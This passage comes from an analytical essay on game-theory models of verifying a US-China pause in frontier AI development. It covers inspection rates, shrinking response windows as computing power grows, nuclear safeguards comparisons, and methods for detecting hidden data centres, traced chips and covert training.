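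In another extension, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares something on a fixed schedule instead. If a run of bad luck leaves the leader with nothing to share, the laggard can't tell this from cheating and the agreement ends, much as weak demand could start a price war in Green and Porter's cartel. Such agreements are still possible for some parameter values. But each extension removes monitoring of only one side, and Stafford and Trager expect that real agreements will often need some ability to detect large-scale cheating.

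These bargains show that rivals can sometimes cooperate even when the prize is decisive, but not that both could agree to stop. The agreement ends the race, but the leader continues its research and is certain to reach transformative AI first. Stafford and Trager compare it to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology, while states that already had the weapons kept them.

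### When repetition makes competition worse

Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It extends its original one-period game with repeated play, preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that come with AI breakthroughs, and finds that each makes competition worse.

In the basic model, a side that races in every period always gets at least R, its payoff in the one-period game, so repetition cannot leave rational players worse off. If repetition makes competition worse, the game must include something the basic model lacks.

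Part of the explanation may be that some gains, such as the advantage from a wonder weapon, carry over from one period to the next. In the running example with δ = 0.9, cheating for one period brings an immediate gain of 2. If the violation goes undetected, a 10% chance of a permanent lead adds 1.8, all of which comes from later periods. But carry-over alone is not enough of an explanation, because greater patience still lowers the required detection probability in the earlier table, where the threat of punishment also grows with patience.

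Repetition does more harm than good only if that threat is weak. A known last period would weaken it, and so would a preemptive strike that destroyed the rival's ability to respond. The threat also disappears if players in the model can respond only to the current balance of capabilities, not to past behaviour. Stafford and Trager point out that an earlier arms-race model excluded cooperation through punishment in this way. Their own results are more favourable partly because their players can respond to a broken agreement and the laggard stays close enough to race.

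Both papers allow for cooperation when the shared danger is large. Root finds that it could become possible once the model includes the accumulating risks of misuse, loss of control and proliferation. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), another RAND study, uses a simpler game. Exactly one of two countries develops artificial general intelligence, and each chooses between a baseline pace and a faster, riskier one. If the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks of going faster, both tend to accelerate. If the perceived risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

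*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which states race even though they expect to end up worse off, because they expect falling behind a rival to be worse. The paper argues that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. This is a good objection to a pause without verification, but inspections followed by a credible response change what a state can expect from a secret advance.

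The chance of detection also affects how much suspicion a complying state can tolerate. So does S, the payoff from losing to a rival's decisive lead, although it had no effect on the basic threshold. Suppose that C = 3, R = 1 and S = −20. If inspectors have a 50% chance of catching a secret project in time, a government will prefer restraint to an open race only if it thinks the chance that its rival is cheating is at most 16%. If inspectors have an 80% chance, it can accept a 32% chance of cheating.

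## The 2026 pause model: a monitoring requirement that rises with computing power

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2040*, which describes a scenario called Plan A in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the two governments strike a deal in 2029 and pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of the best human experts. They restart in 2040, ten years after superintelligence would otherwise have arrived.

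Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a plan that does not require the two governments to trust each other. They would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, trace existing chips through customer records, and move them into data centres that the other side's auditors could inspect. These steps would locate an estimated 98.5% of existing chips.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out how much monitoring a pause of this kind would need and whether both governments would be willing to pay for it. The model covers a single review period and is not a repeated game. Each government decides once whether to pause or to advance in secret, and the game ends after inspectors either discover a secret advance in time or fail to.

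Gan expects that repeated renewal could make agreement easier, because governments would have future cooperation to lose. Renewal would help little if they expected the agreement to fail soon. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman reports that Plan A's own authors see a roughly 48% chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years, or a little over 6% a year if the risk is constant.

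### Catching up with a paused leader

In Gan's main example, one country leads and the other follows six months behind. If the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, the follower needs more than six months to catch up, because much of its earlier progress came from the leader. It could copy the leader's algorithms or train models on the outputs of the leader's models. Gan calls this diffusion, which slows as the gap closes because there is less left to copy.

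In the simplest version, the follower's own research closes the gap by a fixed amount, a, each month, and diffusion closes a fixed share, f, of whatever gap remains. A gap of G then shrinks at a rate of a + fG, and the follower catches up after

ln(1 + u)/f months, where u = fG/a.

The variable u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. If the follower was keeping pace until then, its lag in months was G/(a + fG). A six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up time imply that u is about 3.9, so diffusion supplied about 80% of the follower's progress. This follower closes 69% of the gap in the first six months and needs another six to close the rest.

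These two inputs are judgements from Plan A. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead over China at four to eight months and estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. In Gan's full model, research also speeds up as AI improves and as computing power grows. When that model is fitted to the same inputs, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress.

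The response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. Gan sets the restart time to zero in the main example, which gives a window of 12 months. If the leader cheats instead, Gan simply assumes that the follower also has 12 months to respond.

This way of measuring the window rests on the strong assumption that being overtaken is decisive. Suppose the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out a full 36-month pause. The follower passes the leader's frozen position, but its research is only about 13% as fast as the leader's would be at the same level and date. The leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the level of top human experts first, in month 39.6. In this example, the window therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a government could use it before either side reached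 that level.

### The least that deters and the most that governments will pay

In Gan's model, each country's payoff depends on its chance of avoiding a catastrophe, what it would have if it did, and what it spends. Survival is worth 1 and strategic control is worth 4. The two countries share control equally if both pause or both race, but a country that secretly advances and succeeds gets all of it.

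| Outcome for one side | Chance of catastrophe | Value without a catastrophe | Costs | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret advance (T) | 20% | 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Mutual restraint (C) | 10% | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Open race (R) | 40% | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Holding back while the rival advances (S) | 20% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The payoff for mutual restraint, for example, is 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5. Gan chose these values for illustration and says there is no evidence on which to base the values of survival and control.

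If one side cheats, findings arrive at random at an average rate of m per month. The chance of at least one finding within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). As with separate inspections before a decisive lead, this chance must reach the one-gamble threshold, κ, which requires

m ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)]/w.

The fraction inside the logarithm equals 1 + g, so the minimum depends only on the temptation ratio g and the length of the window. In this model g is 0.7/1.5, or about 0.47, and ln(1 + g) is about 0.383. With a 12-month window, the minimum is 0.383/12 = 0.0319 findings a month. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a violation and would have a 32% chance of finding it within the window.

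So low a chance is enough because a violator gains only 0.7 if it escapes detection and loses 1.5 if it does not.

The threat to restart after a finding is credible because R is greater than S. Gan explains this comparison by breaking the payoffs into their components. Restarting recovers half of the strategic control. That half is worth 2 and the chance of survival is 60%, so the benefit is 1.2. This exceeds the combined loss of 0.8, which consists of 0.6 in extra development costs and 0.2 for the greater risk of losing the value of survival.

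Monitoring also costs each government 27m at the start. At the minimum rate this is 0.86, which leaves it with 1.64, more than the 1.0 it would get from racing without an agreement. Neither government will spend more than the 1.5 it gains from restraint, so the monitoring rate can be at most 1.5/27 = 0.0556 findings a month. An agreement is possible only if the minimum rate for deterrence is no higher than this limit. Gan's limit reflects only the resources spent on monitoring, whereas Coe and Vaynman's upper limit on openness came from the secrets that inspections expose.

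Even within these limits, the two sides may race. A side that pauses while its rival cheats gets 0.73 on average at the minimum rate, before monitoring costs, but it would get 1.0 by advancing too. Racing is therefore also an equilibrium, as in the basic model.

Monitoring above the minimum makes that choice easier. At exactly 0.0319 findings a month, a government that fully trusts its rival is indifferent between pausing and cheating, so any suspicion would lead it to cheat. At 0.04 findings a month, about a quarter more, it would prefer to pause as long as it put the chance that its rival was cheating at 36% or less. At the upper limit of 0.0556, that threshold rises to 64%.

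### Deterrence without protection

At the minimum rate, a government that tried a secret advance would still succeed 68% of the time. The minimum is set so that the attempt is a bad bet on average, because failure, though less likely, would do the government enough harm to outweigh the expected gain from success.

A government that wanted protection even against a rival that deterrence might not stop would set the highest chance of success it could tolerate, β (beta), and require

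m ≥ ln(1/β)/w.

This formula does not include the payoffs, so it holds whatever the violator wants. The table gives the rates for a 12-month window.

| Tolerated chance that a secret advance succeeds | Findings needed per month | Multiple of the deterrence minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 0.032 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.058 | 1.8 |
| 25% | 0.116 | 3.6 |
| 10% | 0.192 | 6 |

Every rate after the first row exceeds 0.0556, the most that the two governments would pay for in Gan's example. Even at that rate, a secret advance begun on the first day would have a 51% chance of success. Monitoring would have to cost less than 30% of what Gan assumes for the governments to buy enough to reduce that chance to 10%.

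The upper limit is too strict in one respect. It includes only the value of monitoring in making the agreement possible, because neither side cheats in the cooperative equilibrium. A government that thought the other side might cheat anyway would also value the chance to catch it, and might pay more for monitoring.

### Why the requirement rises during the pause

In Gan's model, a pause stops the development of more capable AI but not the construction of data centres. Each country's computing power doubles every six months. Quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles the speed of progress, so research capacity doubles every year. A country that starts cheating in the second year of the pause has the same gap to close as one that started on the first day, but its own research is twice as fast.

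Diffusion depends on the size of the gap, so it does not speed up in this way. The window therefore shrinks more slowly than research capacity grows. After 24 months, the follower's own research could begin at four times its original speed, but the window has shrunk only by about half, from 12 months to 5.74.

The fourth column of the table gives the chance of timely detection if the inspectors kept working at the original rate of 0.0319 findings a month. Deterrence requires a chance of at least 32%.

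| Months into the pause | Follower's window (months) | Minimum findings per month | Detection in time at the original rate | Value of restraint after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 32% | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 28% | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 24% | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 20% | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 17% | 0.70 |

Restraint has to be worth more than the 1.0 available from racing, but by month 24 it is worth only 0.70. Inspectors could still deter cheating then, but neither government would agree to pay for the inspections. The minimum rate reaches the upper limit when the window is 6.89 months long (0.383/0.0556), which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

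The visible gap between the two countries stays the same throughout, so it is a poor guide to how much time is left. A fixed deadline for inspectors also fails to reflect the time left. If the treaty required inspectors to discover violations within a year, they could take ten months to discover one that began in month 12 and still meet the standard, but the follower would have caught up 8.61 months after the violation began.

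Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the Plan A scenario, acknowledges the underlying problem in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). He says that if the deal broke down, the parties could resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that Tom Davidson, a critic of the plan, compared this unused capacity to dry tinder.

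Under Plan A's remedy, which AI Futures Project calls mutually assured compute destruction, both sides would lose the data centres built since the deal if it collapsed. Gan's game does not include this remedy. Destroying the new data centres would slow a race that followed a finding, but it could not slow a secret programme before anyone discovered it, so by itself it would not stop the window from shrinking. *Additional research for Plan A* also mentions a version of the plan that would mainly limit computing power instead of algorithms. If computing power did not grow during the pause, the window would stay constant, and so would the monitoring requirement. If it doubled every three months instead of every six, the last date at which Gan's agreement could hold would be month 10.9 instead of month 18.9.

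The month 18.9 result in Gan's example does not predict how long Plan A would last. Gan's pause lasts three years and begins when AI can fully automate coding, while Plan A's lasts five years and begins at a more advanced stage, when AI matches top human experts. The follower in Gan's model also runs its whole national programme in secret. Under Plan A, most of the follower's chips would be in audited data centres, and a fully hidden project could use only the rest. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

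Plan A could also shorten the window. It would require companies to publish nearly everything about how they train AI models, partly to make violations easier to notice, but published research speeds up diffusion. In the simple version of Gan's model, with a six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up time, a 10% increase in the rate of diffusion shortens the catch-up time by about 0.6 months. Transparency would have to increase the rate of findings enough to offset this.

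### Cheaper monitoring, quicker responses and shared safety research

The cost of monitoring has the largest effect on how long the agreement can hold. Halving this cost doubles the rate governments will pay for, so they can accept a window half as long. The table combines changes in cost with different delays between a finding and when the other side restarts its programme.

| Cost of monitoring | Restart at once | Restart after 1 month | Restart after 2 months |
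|---|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | month 31.8 | month 30.6 | month 25.4 |
| Baseline | month 18.9 | month 14.8 | month 10.9 |
| Twice the baseline | never | never | never |

The game applies only until month 31.8 of the 36-month pause, because after that the leader would restart on schedule before a violator could catch up.

Each month of delay in responding to a finding shortens the baseline agreement by about four months, because the delay uses up part of the window from the start and the window reaches its critical length sooner. Governments could therefore make the agreement last longer, even without better inspections, by deciding in advance how to respond to a finding and keeping their research teams ready.

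Gan also considers a requirement that would make restraint more valuable. In the model, both countries continue safety research during the pause, but the follower's is only half as productive as the leader's. If the agreement required the follower to match the leader's safety research, and inspectors verified that it did, the chance of a catastrophe associated with a 36-month pause would fall from 2.3% to 1.6% in Gan's simulation, a cut of 32%.

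If the same cut applies in the game, the 10% risk under mutual restraint falls to 6.8% and C rises from 2.5 to 2.6. The other payoffs do not change, because the follower would go back to its own weaker programme if the agreement failed. A higher C reduces the temptation to cheat and increases what each side will give up for monitoring. The shortest workable window falls from 6.89 to 5.44 months, and the agreement can hold through month 25.5.

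Verifying safety research would also raise the cost of monitoring, but Gan finds that the term still extends the agreement as long as the increase is less than 27%. The increase might stay below that if the same inspectors could check both commitments. However, AI Futures Project warns that regulators would find it very hard to tell safety research from capabilities research, because most projects probably mix the two.

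### Rivals of similar strength

The 12-month window depends on the follower being weak at research and getting most of its progress from the leader. In Gan's fitted model, the follower's research is only as productive as the leader's would be with 1.7% of its computing power. A stronger follower would catch up much faster, because progress from its own research does not slow as the gap closes.

Gan tests this by reducing diffusion and strengthening the follower's own research, so that the follower still starts six months behind and keeps pace with the leader until the pause. If diffusion supplies 61% of the follower's initial progress instead of 81%, the window starts at 9.1 months and the agreement can hold only through month 8.0. At 41%, the agreement can hold only until month 2.5.

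A follower with as much computing power as the leader and no need for diffusion would close the six-month gap in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either side would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could start, because it would need a window of only 3.45 months. But growing computing power would end the agreement after about five months, according to Gan's formula for this case.

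When countries have equal capabilities, a secret advance immediately puts the violator ahead. If any lead were decisive, the other side would have no time to respond, and no amount of monitoring could deter cheating. Gan therefore asks how large a lead would have to be to be decisive, measured in months of full-speed progress at the start of the period the model covers.

| Lead that would be decisive | Last month in which restraint can hold |
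|---|---|
| 6 months | never |
| 9 months | 5.7 |
| 12 months | 12.4 |
| 18 months | 22.8 |

The same measure also applies to cheating by the leader in the main example. Growing computing power would speed up the leader's secret programme too, so the follower's time to respond would shrink. If 12 months of progress were decisive for the leader, restraint could hold only until month 12.4. If the leader needed 18 months of progress, the follower's cheating would still set the limit, at month 18.9.

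How long the agreement could last also depends on the share of strategic control each side expects. If the leader expected 55% and the follower 45%, both in a race and under restraint, the follower would gain less from restraint and more from a successful secret advance, so the agreement would last only until month 10.8. If the follower expected 55% instead, the agreement could last until month 25.7.

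In the discussion under *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a Plan A author says that the party falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal. If China closed the gap, the United States might therefore become more willing to sign, but in Gan's model the same change would make the agreement harder to enforce.

### When a race is too dangerous to restart

The risks of catastrophe are much milder in the payoff table than in Gan's simulation of the same scenario. In the simulation, a full-speed race between the two countries has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, compared with 2.3% for a complete 36-month pause.

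With an 80% risk, the threat to restart is no longer credible. Half of strategic control is worth 2, but with a 20% chance of survival its expected value is only 0.4, less than the 0.6 in extra development costs alone. A leader that discovered cheating would prefer to keep waiting and accept the loss of control. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring could deter it from cheating.

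In the basic model, a more dangerous race makes cheating easier to deter, but only while racing (R) remains better than holding back alone (S). In the pause model, the danger is so great that R falls below S.

The threat becomes credible again once safety research has made a race survivable enough, which Gan finds takes 6.1 months. Until then, the countries would have to keep to the agreement without a credible threat. Deterrence can then work until month 10.4, when the shrinking window makes monitoring too expensive.

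The difficulty remains even when the risks are lower. If one country's full-speed development carried a 25% risk, instead of the 75% Gan normally assumes, a race between the two countries would carry a 28% risk. The threat to restart would be credible from the first day, but each side would gain so little from restraint that it would pay for very little monitoring. The agreement could hold only until month 0.1, or until month 5.3 if monitoring cost half as much.

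The simulated risks depend on what happens when the first country reaches the level of top human experts. Gan's baseline assumes that this ends the danger from the other country's programme, perhaps through defensive action. Under that assumption, a 24-month mutual pause leaves a 7% chance of catastrophe. If both programmes instead continue to the end, the chance rises to 79%, mostly because the follower's safety research is weaker.

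### Findings that both sides accept

In Gan's model, inspectors never make mistakes, and both governments see and believe every finding. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* explains why an AI agreement might lack such clarity. Radar can detect a missile launch, and each nuclear power knows the other can detect it. Evidence of a dangerous AI project might instead depend on a panel of experts who disagree. The post also objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes before the two sides start destroying data centres. A co-author of the plan replies that even a loosely structured deal would improve on the present situation and invites proposals for a better one.

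A true finding that does not lead to a response deters no more than a missed violation. At the start of Gan's pause, the governments will fund monitoring that produces up to 0.0556 findings a month, and deterrence requires only 0.0319, so it works as long as at least 57% of true findings lead to a restart. By month 18 the window has shrunk and the minimum is 97%, so deterrence fails if disputes over evidence leave more than 3% of true findings without a response.

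The game also leaves out false alarms, which Gan notes could make agreement harder. To add them, suppose that any false alarm during the 36-month pause starts an open race, and let m be the total rate of alarms when one side cheats. As in the cartel model, false alarms raise the minimum, and here they also reduce what each side will pay for monitoring. At the baseline cost, an agreement could start only if false alarms came less than about once every 17 years, a rate equivalent to a 16% chance of at least one during the pause.

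Other simplifications affect the dates in different directions. A secret advance in the game continues until it succeeds or inspectors find it, so a violator cannot stop for a while to avoid attention. Gan also leaves out discounting and the chance of a catastrophe before the game ends. Including them would reduce the violator's loss from being caught late and bring the closing dates forward. The growth of computing power is set outside the model, although a pause might change how much companies and governments invest in data centres. The window would shrink more slowly if investment fell because the most advanced systems were off limits, and faster if governments built more in case the agreement failed.

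## Detection in practice: nuclear safeguards and hidden AI computing

Deterring cheating requires an 11% chance of detection per period in the running example, and about one finding for every 31 months of cheating in Gan's main example. The models cannot show whether inspectors could achieve either figure. Nuclear inspectors have worked to numerical targets for decades, but those targets did not come from models of deterrence. Researchers have begun to estimate what AI inspectors could find, but most of their estimates are of quantities other than p or q.

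### Three inspections or seven

In the 1963 test-ban talks, the Soviets offered three inspections a year and the Americans asked for seven. Both numbers were political positions rather than technical estimates. Inspections mattered because seismometer readings could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. An inspection could settle a doubtful case, but it also gave the inspectors a chance to spy. According to Daley, the two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, so agreeing on five inspections might not have produced a ban.

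Whether three or seven visits would deter a secret test depends on how many tremors remain unexplained. Suppose there are 50 a year, one of them is a secret test, and inspectors choose at random which to visit. Three visits have a 6% chance of including the test, and seven have a 14% chance. With the payoffs of the running example and δ = 0.9, seven visits would deter the test and three would not. Three would be enough if better seismometers left only 20 tremors unexplained, but even seven would be too few if there were 100.

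A state that needed a series of tests would be easier to catch. If five of the 50 tremors were tests, three visits would have a 28% chance of finding at least one, and seven would have a 55% chance. Dresher's inspection game, published a year before the dispute, covered how to use a fixed number of visits but not how many a treaty should allow.

### How the IAEA sets its targets

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary* sets out the quantities, times and probabilities the agency uses to plan inspections. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive. The conversion time is how long the state would need to turn that material into metal weapon components.

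| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| The same materials in pure compounds, such as oxides | the same | 1–3 weeks |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | the same | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

These are technical estimates based on cautious assumptions. The conversion times assume that the state has already built and tested every facility it needs and has finished the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. They leave out the time to transport the material and assemble the device. Inspectors use them to decide how often to visit, so they play much the same role as the response window in an AI agreement. But a conversion time depends on chemistry and engineering, which change slowly, while the window in Gan's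 pause model halves in two years.

To decide how many items to check, the IAEA uses a statistical formula. If a store holds N items and a diverter would have to tamper with at least D of them to obtain a significant quantity, inspectors check

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

items, where β is the chance of missing the diversion that they are willing to accept. Suppose a store holds 100 containers with 2 kg of plutonium each, so a diverter would have to empty four. Inspectors would check 44 containers for a 90% chance of detection, 16 for a 50% chance and 6 for a 20% chance. The IAEA calls these three levels high, medium and low. The actual chance may be lower because instruments make mistakes. If a measurement had only an 80% chance of identifying a container that a diverter had tampered with, checking 44 would give an 82% chance of detection instead of 90%.

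The formula gives the workload needed for a chosen probability, but not which probability to choose. The IAEA expects better detection to deter more, but calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable". When planning inspections, it considers a state's nuclear industry, legal obligations and record of cooperation, but deliberately does not judge whether the state intends to acquire a weapon. In the repeated-game models, by contrast, the required accuracy depends on how much the state would gain by cheating.

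### Why the false alarm rate is usually 1%

Plants that process nuclear material in bulk always have small discrepancies in their accounts, because no measurement is exact. Inspectors test whether the amount missing is too large to be a measurement error. The IAEA generally sets the false alarm probability for such tests at a low value, such as 1%, to limit the number of discrepancies it has to investigate. It does not base this figure on how much a false alarm would harm the two sides.

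A strict standard of evidence can make detection very unlikely. Suppose a state diverts 8 kg of plutonium from a plant whose accounts have a measurement error with a standard deviation of 8 kg. A test with a 1% false alarm probability has only a 9% chance of detecting the loss, while a test with a 5% false alarm probability has a 26% chance. If every alarm started a permanent race, deterrence in the running example would require a 13% chance of detection with the stricter test and 21% with the looser one. Only the looser test would therefore deter the diversion.

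However, an IAEA alarm starts an investigation, which changes the comparison. Suppose investigators dismiss 95% of false alarms and wrongly dismiss 10% of true ones. Under the looser standard, the false-alarm probability q falls from 5% to 0.25%, and the detection probability p falls from 26% to 23%. The minimum detection probability is then less than 12%, well below the system's 23%. An AI inspectorate could also use sensitive first tests if it had a reliable way to check their results before either government responded.

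The IAEA's 20%, 50% and 90% levels apply to sampling from a known stock, not to the chance of finding a secret plant. The agency strengthened its methods in the 1990s after undeclared material and activities were discovered in some states. This work led to a new model agreement in 1997 that gave inspectors more information and access.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models the chance that a secret weapons programme is discovered. It calibrates this chance to the IAEA's 90% target for detecting diversions and infers that inspectors would miss about 10% of undeclared enrichment. But the 90% figure is a planning target for checking known material, so it isn't evidence of how often inspectors find undeclared enrichment plants.

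### Violations large enough to matter

During the Senate's review of the INF Treaty in 1988, Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to the Reagan administration, defined effective verification as the ability to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit. This standard, which American officials used for treaties with the Soviet Union, specified no probability of detection. It was a political test of whether the United States should accept a treaty, and applying it required military judgements about which violations would matter and how quickly the country could respond, as well as technical estimates of what US intelligence could detect.

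The standard allows inspectors to miss small violations, as American officials expected under the INF Treaty. It also gives inspectors more time to detect smaller violations, since these usually take longer to affect the balance between the two sides.

In the simple version of Gan's model, a follower using all its computing power catches up in 12 months. Research speed in the model grows with the square root of computing power, so a secret project with 10% of the follower's computing power would do its own research at 32% of the original speed. If it could still copy the leader's methods as quickly as before, it would need about 20 months to catch up, or 28 months with 1% of the computing power.

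If payoffs were unchanged, the minimum rate of findings would fall from 0.032 a month for the full programme to 0.020 and 0.014 for the smaller projects. These projects would be harder to find, but inspectors would have more time to look. The calculation probably overstates the payoff from a small project, which might lack the computing power to make full use of the leader's methods.

### How small a hidden data centre can be

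In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask how small a secret AI facility must be to escape detection. They measure size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. A facility with 10,000 of these chips needs about 10 megawatts (MW) of power.

They divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping violations at monitored sites, bringing all new chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that a state has hidden. They sort the measures in eight published proposals by task and estimate where each task would fail as the computing power needed for a violation falls. Finding hidden chips becomes impractical first. Monitored sites remain controllable because inspectors can shut them down as a last resort. New chips are traceable because very few companies can make them, and governments could halt production if tracing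 failed.

Their main evidence is a data centre's cooling equipment. Epoch AI, a research organisation that maps large AI data centres, identifies them in satellite images by their cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. A 10 MW facility would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it needs large cooling towers or chillers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of 18,500 square metres or less have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. Such equipment on a small building is therefore suspicious. At 1 MW, a data centre can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. At 0.1 MW, it fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive cooling equipment.

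Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a computer program that identifies data centres in satellite images. It found every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Four misses are weak evidence of where detection fails, because a program with a 50% chance of spotting each small site would still miss all four about 6% of the time. False alarms also matter, because a program that searched a million buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand would leave inspectors with a thousand false alarms to check.

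Electricity records become less useful below about the same size. One estimate, which probably leaves some out, is that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 MW. A 0.1 MW facility would be hard to pick out among millions of medium-sized commercial customers.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most facilities with roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody tried to hide them. In their LessWrong summary, *Is a pause enforceable*, they infer that a pause seems enforceable as long as dangerous training requires more chips than that.

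This inference is too strong for an agreement between rivals, because a state that broke the agreement would have a strong reason to hide its facility. The paper finds that active concealment could hide sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although it considers the larger size difficult to hide. The figure could also be too high, because it rests on a single analysis of public information and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

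Public searches can miss data centres much larger than 10 MW, the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to become difficult. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some data centres are too obscure to appear in news reports or databases, and that many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant share of AI computing power. The two figures are compatible because Epoch AI searches public sources with a small team, whereas a treaty inspectorate could examine whole regions systematically.

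### What an undetected site could train

Whether a 10,000-chip limit is good enough depends on what the agreement prohibits. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examine would ban outright any single training run above a threshold, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP across the proposals. The table shows how long a site would take to reach three of these thresholds if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of an H100's peak speed.

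| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Power | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 9.5 months | 8 years | 790 years |

A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would be fairly easy to enforce against sites too small for satellites to identify. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would be harder to enforce, because a site with 1,000 chips could exceed it in a month and quarterly inspectors might arrive after the run had finished. A stricter treaty with a lower limit would therefore prohibit more of the dangerous systems but make many more buildings worth checking.

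Detection will become harder as better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given capability. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that developers may learn to train models across many scattered machines, including consumer hardware, which the analysis does not cover. A large project could then be spread across small sites.

### Missing chips

Inspectors can also work from the number of chips produced. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. They expect that further work could trace all but about a million of the remaining 4.5 million. A million chips is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, but it is a hundred times the size of the smallest site they consider reliably detectable. Plan A is more optimistic and estimates that tracing would locate 98.5% of existing chips, but the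 other 1.5% of today's stock would still be about 300,000 chips.

Chip smuggling provides some evidence of how many diverted chips go unnoticed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China in violation of American export controls by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations provide evidence of nearly 300,000. Public evidence therefore covers about 45% of the smuggled chips at the median estimate and about 19% at the upper end.

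These percentages are not annual detection probabilities, because the evidence accumulated over several years. Nor does it necessarily show where the chips are now. The smugglers were evading export controls, which gave American inspectors no right to search Chinese data centres. Under a treaty, inspectors might have better access, but a government hiding chips might be more careful than a commercial smuggler.

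### Watching known sites

Detection is much easier once inspectors know where the chips are. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether an electricity meter outside the operator's control could reveal secret training at a site declared to be used only for inference, which means running finished models for users. Training alternates between intense computation and communication among chips about once a second, so power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm.

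In simulations, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false alarm rate. Of the eight ways the researchers tried to disguise the rhythm, only one was effective, hiding training in up to 73% of the five-minute readings. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87% of these runs, with a 0.1% false alarm rate. In small-scale training experiments, this disguise roughly doubled the computing power needed for a given result, and more than tripled it in the worst case.

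Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre. An earlier method they describe, which used the chips' own power and activity records, was 98% accurate on ordinary workloads but only 43% to 87% accurate on the hardest disguised ones. Real operators might also find disguises that the simulations did not include.

False alarms add up when inspectors repeat a test often, even if the rate per test is low. If a meter gave one result a day, with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per result and independent errors, an honest site would have a 31% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A hundred honest sites would produce about 37 false alarms a year. If any alarm from a single site started a permanent race, the running example would require a yearly detection probability of 72%. Meter alarms could therefore prompt an inspection, but they should not trigger a race by themselves.

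Cloud companies could watch for another kind of evasion, in which developers split or modify their workloads to avoid regulation. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist propose a detection method based on what cloud providers can realistically observe. They conclude that detection is likely feasible, but the method's success rate would have to be measured before anyone could use it as p.

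### What the models still need

None of these estimates gives the chance per period that inspectors would find a covert national AI project.

| Estimate | What it measures | What a repeated-game model still needs |
|---|---|---|
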